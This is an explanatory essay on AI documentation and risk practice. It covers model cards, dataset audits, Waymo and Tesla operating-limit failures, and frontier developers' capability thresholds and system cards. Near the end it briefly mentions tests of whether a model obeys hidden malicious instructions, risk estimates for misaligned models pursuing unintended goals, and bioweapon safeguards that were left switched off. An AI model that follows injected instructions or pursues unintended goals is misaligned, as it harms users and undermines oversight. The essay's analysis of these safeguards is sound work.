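Developers usually explained how they had trained a model, which mainly helps other developers, but seldom described its limits or test results. Those who did report results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, so the charity that wanted to screen care-home residents would rarely have found the breakdown of results it needed.

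The program searched for keywords, so it could have missed sections with unusual headings, which are common. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight. A buyer comparing models therefore cannot rely on finding the same section in each card.

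A manual review of model cards also found large gaps. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked 39 items on the cards of 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, 99% had nothing on unsuitable uses, and 68% had nothing on the training data. For 23% of the models, the annotators could not tell which output label stood for which sentiment.

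Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that about 88% of developers who reported a score overstated their model's performance, but their evidence does not support this. Most cards did not identify the test data, so the researchers retested the models on other datasets, where a lower score may only reflect distribution shift. On 1,000 new Reddit comments, the models averaged 0.41 out of 1, compared with the developers' reported average of 0.74. A user with unusual text could learn little from the reported score, even if it was accurate.

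A thorough card is also a poor guide to a model's quality. In the same study, a card's completeness correlated only weakly with the model's performance (at most 0.23). It correlated more strongly with the model's download ranking (about 0.6), perhaps because developers have more reason to document popular models.

The best cards are much fuller. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 cards of popular models and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. But even good cards have typical gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements. Earlier studies had praised half of these cards. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developers would keep the model accurate after release.

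### Adapting an open-weight model

Chae and colleagues argue that the model cards of open-weight models are inadequate for people who build on the models. Their keyword search found safety information in about 75% of the cards they sampled. But a card can meet that standard just by warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without giving a test method, a failure rate or the conditions in which the safeguards fail.

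They also want developers to disclose a model's heritage. Developers often train a new model on text generated by an older model, or train it to imitate the older model's answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's faults. A company that adapts the new model will not know to look for those faults unless someone tells it about the older one.

The amount of safety information depended on the developer. Model cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The number of downloads barely predicted how much safety information a card contained. This last result differs from the earlier studies, probably because every model in this sample was already very popular.

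Only 21% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Most of the 500 models came with a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows use for any purpose, and Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides the policy. Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen cards did not mention it. The researchers propose a standard safety card, standard use policies, and licences written specifically for models.

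### Wrong licences and illegal images

A dataset's documentation can be wrong as well as incomplete. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models. The auditors traced each dataset back to its sources and compared the original licence with the one listed on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. Many of the errors made a licence look more permissive than the creators had intended.

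The data's creators had often stated their licence terms, but people lost or changed them when they copied, combined and re-uploaded the data. Better documentation could have prevented much of this. If each copy had linked to its source, the next user could have checked the licence in minutes.

The German non-profit LAION released the image dataset LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, which software had gathered from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. He had started with images that LAION's software rated as probably unsafe, then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

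LAION had written a datasheet but could not document images that it did not know about. Checking a random sample would hardly have helped. If the dataset contained only the 3,226 images that Thiel suspected, a reviewer would have needed to view about 5.4 million random images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

A more specific datasheet question, such as whether anyone had compared the images with databases of known abuse material, might have led LAION to run that check before release. If LAION still hadn't run it, an honest "no" would have alerted users that they needed to do it themselves.

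### Engineers with and without a datasheet

A complete and accurate document is useless if nobody acts on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers act on documentation by asking 23 of them to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 sample photographs, 89% of which showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd randomly chose 11 engineers to also receive a datasheet, which acknowledged that the data contained mostly white men and that the people photographed might not have consented.

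The engineers thought aloud as they worked for about 25 minutes. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. In a group this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than one time in five.

Boyd then interviewed the engineers, and by the end all 12 who had worked without a datasheet had raised a problem. Five of them did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. A manager who asked that question might have achieved as much as the datasheet did.

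Boyd also found weak evidence that the datasheet affected decisions. All four engineers who considered looking for a different dataset had the datasheet. But Boyd observed few decisions during the exercise, and some came only in answer to interview questions. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers were probably more alert than usual to racial bias and policing.

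Liang and colleagues tested a different decision, whether to download a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The estimated effect is

(change for models with new cards) − (change for the other models).

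Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group, so the cards had no visible effect. The other 16 models received their cards a week later, and their downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is not very convincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches.

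More downloads are not necessarily better decisions, either. A frank card for the eye-disease model should have persuaded the charity not to use it.

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies and found little direct evidence that documentation improves outcomes. Only seven of the empirical studies observed people in their normal work. Many practitioners skimmed the documents and then asked a colleague, which is seldom possible if another company built the model. In one laboratory study, a significant proportion of non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Some practitioners who recognised an ethical problem lacked the authority to change the product.

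These studies are very weak evidence for documentation, which the EU is making compulsory. Most were small or measured something other than harm, so they don't show that documentation fails either. The case for documentation still depends mainly on the plausible argument that people cannot act on facts they don't have.

### Cost, honesty and outdated cards

One objection is that good documentation takes too much effort. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often expect no credit for it, and that the people who write it often don't benefit from it. When practitioners are short of time, they copy text from other systems or leave questions blank. The writing can be quick, as in Liang's experiment, where each card took about 40 minutes, but testing takes much longer. The hospital group had to collect and grade 200 handheld photographs of diseased eyes before it could report how many cases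 its model missed.

Developers report on their own systems, which is why Mitchell and colleagues also recommended outside audits. The licence audit and Thiel's search found faults that the original documents had missed, but the auditors could do this only because the datasets were public.

Mamirov and colleagues automated a more limited audit. Their program searches the web for a developer's public documents, and three language models then grade each required topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Leading companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft scored about 80%, and most others scored less than 60%. Grading 50 models cost under $3 in total, so regulators could afford to repeat it every week. However, the program grades only what a developer has written, so a detailed but false statement would get full marks.

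Documents also go out of date. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely revise them after a major change to a model. Software can update some entries, such as training settings, but a person has to explain why the team made a particular choice. Winecoff and Bogen therefore expect the entries that matter most for managing risk to be the most likely to go out of date.

Critics also suspect that some documentation is only for show, and findings by Liang and colleagues give this view some support. Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 used text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer more than they inform the user, appeared in 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models but in only 12% of limitations sections overall.

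Legal duties could make developers take documentation more seriously, because a regulator can demand evidence and punish false statements. But the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Chae and colleagues write that European and Californian rules on disclosing safety risks apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and therefore do not cover many open-weight models. Legal duties could also lead developers to document only what the rules require. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often care more about compliance than about ethics, and may overlook new problems that existing policies do not cover.

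### Cards written by language models

In 2025, roughly 600,000 models on Hugging Face had no model card. Writing the missing cards by hand would take about 400,000 hours, at 40 minutes per card. A language model could write them far more cheaply, and could revise a card whenever a developer changed the model it described.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write model cards for 48 models, using research papers, configuration files and similar material. Of these cards, 54% were entirely correct. The rest typically had an error in one section, usually because a cited source did not support the statement or because the language model had speculated. The generated cards differed most from the human-written ones in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

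These results probably overstate how well the method would work for the models that most need it. The researchers chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words. They found that research papers contributed most to the quality of the new cards, but a model with no card will often have no paper either.

Rearranging existing cards under standard headings was more reliable. A typical card lost 4.5% of its pieces of information, and only 1.9% of all sections contained misplaced material. Rearranging cards this way could largely solve the problem of usage information appearing under 97 different names.

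Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, set language models a harder task, which was to write 2,541 cards for models and datasets from research papers alone. They compared each card with a reference card based on the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page. One of their measures was

completeness = (reference fields that the new card also fills in) / (all fields filled in on the reference card).

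A language model that fills in 18 of 20 fields scores 90% on this measure of completeness, even if it invented four of the entries. Zhang and colleagues assessed the quality of the text separately and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Language models had also drafted and edited the reference cards, although two human experts gave a sample of them an average of about 4.1 out of 5. Three language models' drafts on ethical considerations agreed closely, mainly because the sources contained so little about the subject.

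Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same material. But Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation would still apply, because dataset creators would not have to think about their choices. A language model also cannot summarise a test that nobody has run, so if the hospital group had never separated its results by age and camera, a generated card could not do so either. An AI agent could calculate the separate rates, but only if the group gave it the model and enough labelled photographs for each age group and camera.

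## Whether operating limits can be stated and enforced

A model card can describe the conditions a system handles badly, but an operating limit should keep the system out of them. For a limit to work, engineers have to list the conditions that matter, and the system has to detect when it has left them and respond correctly. Somebody also has to keep people from using the system where it was not designed to work. If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time when the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed only about 81% of the time.

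In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) call the validation of operational design domains (ODDs) an open research question. They suggest adding a safety margin around the expected conditions, or warning the operator when the system nears the edge of those conditions, but accept that the edge may be hard to detect.

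Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, provides some of the best evidence on how these steps fail in practice. Its robotaxis drive at level 4, with nobody on board ready to take over. When Waymo recalls them for a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describing what the cars did wrong and how it changed them.

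### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). KTRK reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that ran the software without a driver.

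Detection worked in this case, but the response failed. The list of permitted conditions was also too broad, since Waymo had allowed the car onto that road in that weather. The company narrowed the limits the same day with weather-related controls and map changes.

This interim remedy should reduce how often the cars meet flooded roads, but it does not change what a car does when it meets one. A burst water main could flood a road on a dry day, when weather controls would not keep cars away. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), states that Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May.

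Waymo's cars had more persistent trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of incidents. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

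Planned roadworks should be among the easier conditions to list, because they are scheduled in advance. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned construction zones, software that recognises construction zones more reliably, and a rule that slows the car when it may be in one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The remedy was not enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

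On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from them, but it has no software fix yet, so it is keeping its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

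Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is partly a social activity and that companies will have to solve social situations as they come up. This makes it very hard to write an operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can list rolling roadblocks once they know about them, but there is no obvious end to the ways people might direct traffic.

### School buses and a remote assistant's mistake

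In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights while children get on or off. From September 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly classify a car as blocking the bus, and the car would then move out of the way.

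Detection again worked, but the response failed. Waymo's earlier releases had included the feature for making way for buses without this effect, so the fault resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, in which a change to one part of a system alters how another part behaves.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. But on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

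A simple operating limit would have prevented this incident. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when students are usually picked up and dropped off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to the company. A clock could enforce this limit almost perfectly. The incident happened at 7:55 on a school morning, so Waymo evidently had at least one car on the road during pick-up.

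NHTSA began reviewing the December recall on 9 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not see every violation.

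| Incident | Step that failed | Waymo's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Response; the list of permitted conditions was also too broad | Tighter weather and map limits while it developed a final remedy |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Detection in Phoenix; detection, response or both in the Bay Area | New software and better identification of planned zones |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Detection or response | No freeway driving until it has a software remedy |
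| Officer directing traffic | Detection, when something hid the officer | New software |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Response | New software |
| School bus, January 2026 | Detection, by the remote assistant | Investigation continues |

Misuse does not appear in the table because Waymo owns the cars and decides where they go. It could impose the new flood limits on its whole fleet in a day.

### Waymo's crash record

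Despite these faults, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers on city streets. Waymo publishes the comparison below, in crashes per million miles. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
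| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo takes its own figures from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figures from police records. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

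An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's president concluded that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

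Robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, which probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries somewhat. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. But an empty car can still injure a pedestrian, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

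The lack of freeway data is a bigger problem for judging Waymo's operating limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the institute's study period, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways. The crash record therefore provides almost no evidence about the conditions behind the June recall and the closed-lane recall.

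Crash rates also exclude hazards that have not yet caused harm. The closed-lane incidents and the school-bus violations in the December recall caused no collisions, so they did not affect the rates. A road worker would still have good reason to object to a car entering a closed lane at speed.

Limits that are too strict can also cause harm. If a limit moved a million miles of ordinary street driving from Waymo to average human drivers, Waymo's figures imply there would be about three more injury crashes. Regulators should therefore prefer limits on the conditions in which the cars do badly, such as the freeway ban, to general restrictions on driving.

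### How often detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Waymo's engineers can train a car to recognise cones or floodwater because they know these matter. An out-of-distribution detector has to flag inputs that nobody thought to list, which is harder.

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, measures how well such detectors work on photographs. One of its tests takes a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and checks whether a detector can flag images from other categories. In 2024 Xu and colleagues reported results for SCALE, one of the best detectors of its kind at the time. When set to accept 95% of images from those 1,000 categories, SCALE missed about 17% of images that were very different from the training data and about 60% of those that resembled it.

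The 60% figure is probably more relevant to a car, because a closed lane looks much like an open one. The comparison is loose, since the benchmark tests unfamiliar kinds of object rather than unfamiliar road conditions. Newer detectors may also do better.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar but resembles the training data. In 100,000 images, a detector with these error rates would catch 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A car that stopped for every alarm would be useless, so engineers would have to raise the alarm threshold and miss more unfamiliar images.

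Monitors that compare measurements with stated limits have a simpler task. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tested monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) in flight, where sensors can be noisy, slow or briefly unavailable in ways that a simulation may not reproduce. A flight test can show whether a monitor detects in time that the aircraft has crossed a listed limit, but not whether the list is complete. It would reveal an omission only if the aircraft happened to meet a dangerous condition that nobody had listed.

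### Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Operating limits are much harder to enforce when users own the system. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's manuals, its steering feature, Autosteer, was intended for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

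In May 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car, on Autopilot, hit a lorry that was crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they designed them for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforced the restrictions. A second Florida driver died in a very similar crash in March 2019. The other five carmakers replied to the board, but Tesla had still not formally done so in October 2021, when the board's chair wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk.

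Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This argument has some merit, since a supervised system might help an attentive driver on many kinds of road. But it depends on the driver's supervision, and the NTSB was concerned that drivers stop paying attention when a system usually works.

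This dispute is mainly about whether to enforce a limit, because the limit is easy to state and detect. A car with satellite positioning and a good map can usually detect whether it is on a controlled-access highway. General Motors restricts its Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped, so the approach is practical.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the analysis but sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block Autosteer on other roads.

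NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a review of the recall, because updated cars had continued to crash and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. Warnings are a much weaker safeguard than a limit the driver cannot override, because they leave the decision to the person whose inattention is the problem.

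### Testing whether a stated domain is complete enough

Engineers can estimate how many dangerous conditions a list leaves out, although no test can prove that the list is complete. Before release, two teams could list dangerous conditions independently. If one team lists 80, the other lists 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the second team has found 60% of the first team's conditions. This suggests that its 60 conditions are about 60% of all dangerous conditions, for a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are probably missing. More could be missing, because conditions that are hard for one team to imagine are usually hard for the other as well. Including police officers, road workers and school staff in one team would make the lists more independent.

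After release, operators could use a method that statisticians developed for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If a fleet has recorded N hazardous events, and N₁ of them are the only example of their type, the probability that the next event will be of a new type is roughly

N₁ / N.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 400 hazardous events, of which 20 are each the only one of their type. About 5% of future events should then be of a type that nobody has seen. If a hazardous event occurs every 100,000 miles, the fleet will meet a new type about once in two million miles. NHTSA put Waymo's driving in 2025 at about two million miles a week, so a fleet that drives that much would meet a new type about once a week. Whether this is acceptable depends on how badly the cars handle hazards that are new to them.

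The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. A company that enters a new city or starts driving on freeways needs to collect new evidence there. Waymo's software had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, but that driving had not prepared it for freeway construction zones. The company also has to record events that caused no harm and classify them honestly, because defining each type broadly could make the number of new types look smaller.

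Outsiders would need access to these records. In federal crash reports, the operator itself states whether the car was within its ODD. For example, the report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists a Waymo car as within its ODD when it crashed on a freeway in clear weather. Without the full written ODD, a reader cannot check this answer or tell whether the company changed the limits after an incident.

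A regulator could require the operator to publish its operating domain before each expansion, along with the highest rate of unlisted hazards it will accept. The operator would stage each listed hazard on a test track to check the car's response, then expand only while the measured rate of unlisted hazards stayed below the published figure. It would set a separate limit on repeat incidents involving listed hazards. A strict limit on repeat incidents would probably have taken Waymo's cars off freeways in October 2026, before the three incidents on 9 November.

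## Whether these methods work for general-purpose models and agents

Waymo's engineers could not list everything their cars would meet, but they knew the cars would carry passengers on the roads of particular cities. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, knows much less about how it will be used. One customer may draft contracts with it and another may summarise medical notes.

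Most of the methods described so far require something that a general-purpose model lacks by default. Hazard analysis and model cards start from an intended use, and operating limits require a bounded setting. A datasheet requires a dataset that somebody can describe, but developers train language models on text from much of the public web. The main dispute is over how to respond to these gaps. One side would fill them by assessing each application separately. The leading developers instead look for dangers that a model could pose in any application.

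### Assessing one application at a time

Khlaaf, who objected to using FMEA on trained models, argues in the same 2023 paper that nobody can evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. She would therefore require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within an operational design domain (ODD).

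An ODD for a car lists roads and weather, which mean little for a language model. Khlaaf replaces them with five categories:

- the application, such as health or law;
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system processes and those who check its outputs;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
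- protected characteristics, such as age, race or language;
- the organisation's assets, such as data, money and staff.

Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes for the doctor who takes over at night. The table shows how the hospital might record two hazards.

| Field | First hazard | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits a penicillin allergy | Summaries omit more symptoms for patients who spoke through an interpreter |
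| Trigger | Only one old nursing note mentions the allergy | The notes contain short, second-hand descriptions |
| Application | Health | Health |
| People | Night doctor, who relies on the summary | Patient, whom the summary describes |
| Vector | Input data | Input data |
| Protected characteristic | None | Language |
| Asset | Patient records | Patient records |
| Possible effect | The doctor prescribes penicillin | The doctor misses a diagnosis |

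The hospital then rates each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). An allergic reaction can kill, so the first hazard has severity 1. If tests showed that the model omitted one recorded allergy in 200, the frequency would be C ("occasional"), which in Khlaaf's example covers rates between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The rating would be 1C. The C describes how often the hazard occurs. Patients would be harmed less often, because most of them would not need penicillin that night.

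To reduce the risk, the hospital could have an ordinary program copy the allergy list from the patient's record onto every summary. If omissions then fell below one in 1,000, the rating would improve to 1D. The hospital would repeat the process until it had dealt with all the risks it considered unacceptable.

This is a lot of work. Even for one application, Khlaaf's eight main types of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets give 1,064 combinations, not counting vectors. Most would be irrelevant to a summary, but she wants assessors to consider every category even where they see no risk. The hospital would have to start again if it also wanted the model to write letters to patients.

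Finding the frequencies is a harder problem. Khlaaf leaves this outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem for AI systems. The hospital is fairly well placed to solve it, since it can test the model on old notes. To be 95% confident that omissions are below one in 1,000, it would need to check about 3,000 summaries of notes that mention an allergy and find no omissions. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model with a new version.

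### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Leading developers start from a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and identify the model capabilities that would make it much more likely. They define those capabilities as thresholds and test each new model against them. If a model has reached a threshold, or they cannot rule out that it has, they add safeguards before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) applies this method to chemical and biological weapons, using two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2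 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the later versions. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, the system often passes it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

OpenAI uses a similar scheme. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model but limited its cybersecurity work to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code, and blocked it from writing programs that exploit security flaws.

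The developers' best argument against relying on Khlaaf's method is that attackers do not declare an intended use. A hospital assessing its summarising tool, for example, would have no reason to test whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. Only the developer can run that test before everyone has access to the model.

Khlaaf would reply that a general test cannot establish that any particular use is safe. A model well below every threshold could still omit an allergy. She also objects to treating alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match human values) as safety. In her terms, alignment is a requirement about what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm it may cause even when it does that. For example, a car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement forbids it to change lanes if that would force another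 driver to brake or swerve sharply. Similarly, a model that obeyed an instruction to keep summaries under 100 words might drop the allergy to save space.

OpenAI calls alignment its primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour in Astra, with monitoring as an additional layer. This claim is narrower than the one Khlaaf attacks because it concerns only misaligned behaviour. A developer's thresholds and a hospital's own tests mostly cover different harms, so the hospital still needs to run its tests, and the developer cannot leave the risk of weapons to its customers.

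It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because many of the tests are now too easy for current models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

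METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Safeguards can also fail because they are not switched on. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have revealed this failure, because the problem was in how the company operated the system around the model.

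### What system cards and risk reports contain

A system card is much longer than the one- or two-page model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and covers the safeguards as well as the model. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is a good example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through its contents, which include:

- a summary of how Anthropic trained the model;
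- tests against the thresholds in its safety policy, including those for biological weapons and for automating AI research;
- METR's report on the model's capabilities;
- an update on the risk that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend;
- tests of its cybersecurity skills and of its safeguards against harmful requests;
- tests of its behaviour as an agent, including whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads;
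- an assessment of the model's own welfare.

This is far more evidence about severe risks than most cards on Hugging Face contain. But it does not include the number the night doctor's hospital most needs, because Anthropic has not tested the model on that hospital's notes. System cards also say little about training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) described the whole industry as opaque about training data, computing power, how people use its models and how those models affect society. It also listed Anthropic among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact.

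A risk report covers a developer's models and safeguards together, including models that it uses only internally. Anthropic published one on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release. The report also made public the gap in the biological safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says the report is 186 pages long and credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, provided that it has not left out the worst of them. Readers cannot check this from the report alone.

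### METR's review of the August report

METR could check one part because, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it a private version of the report, test scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build its successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards and outside reviewers are ready for them.

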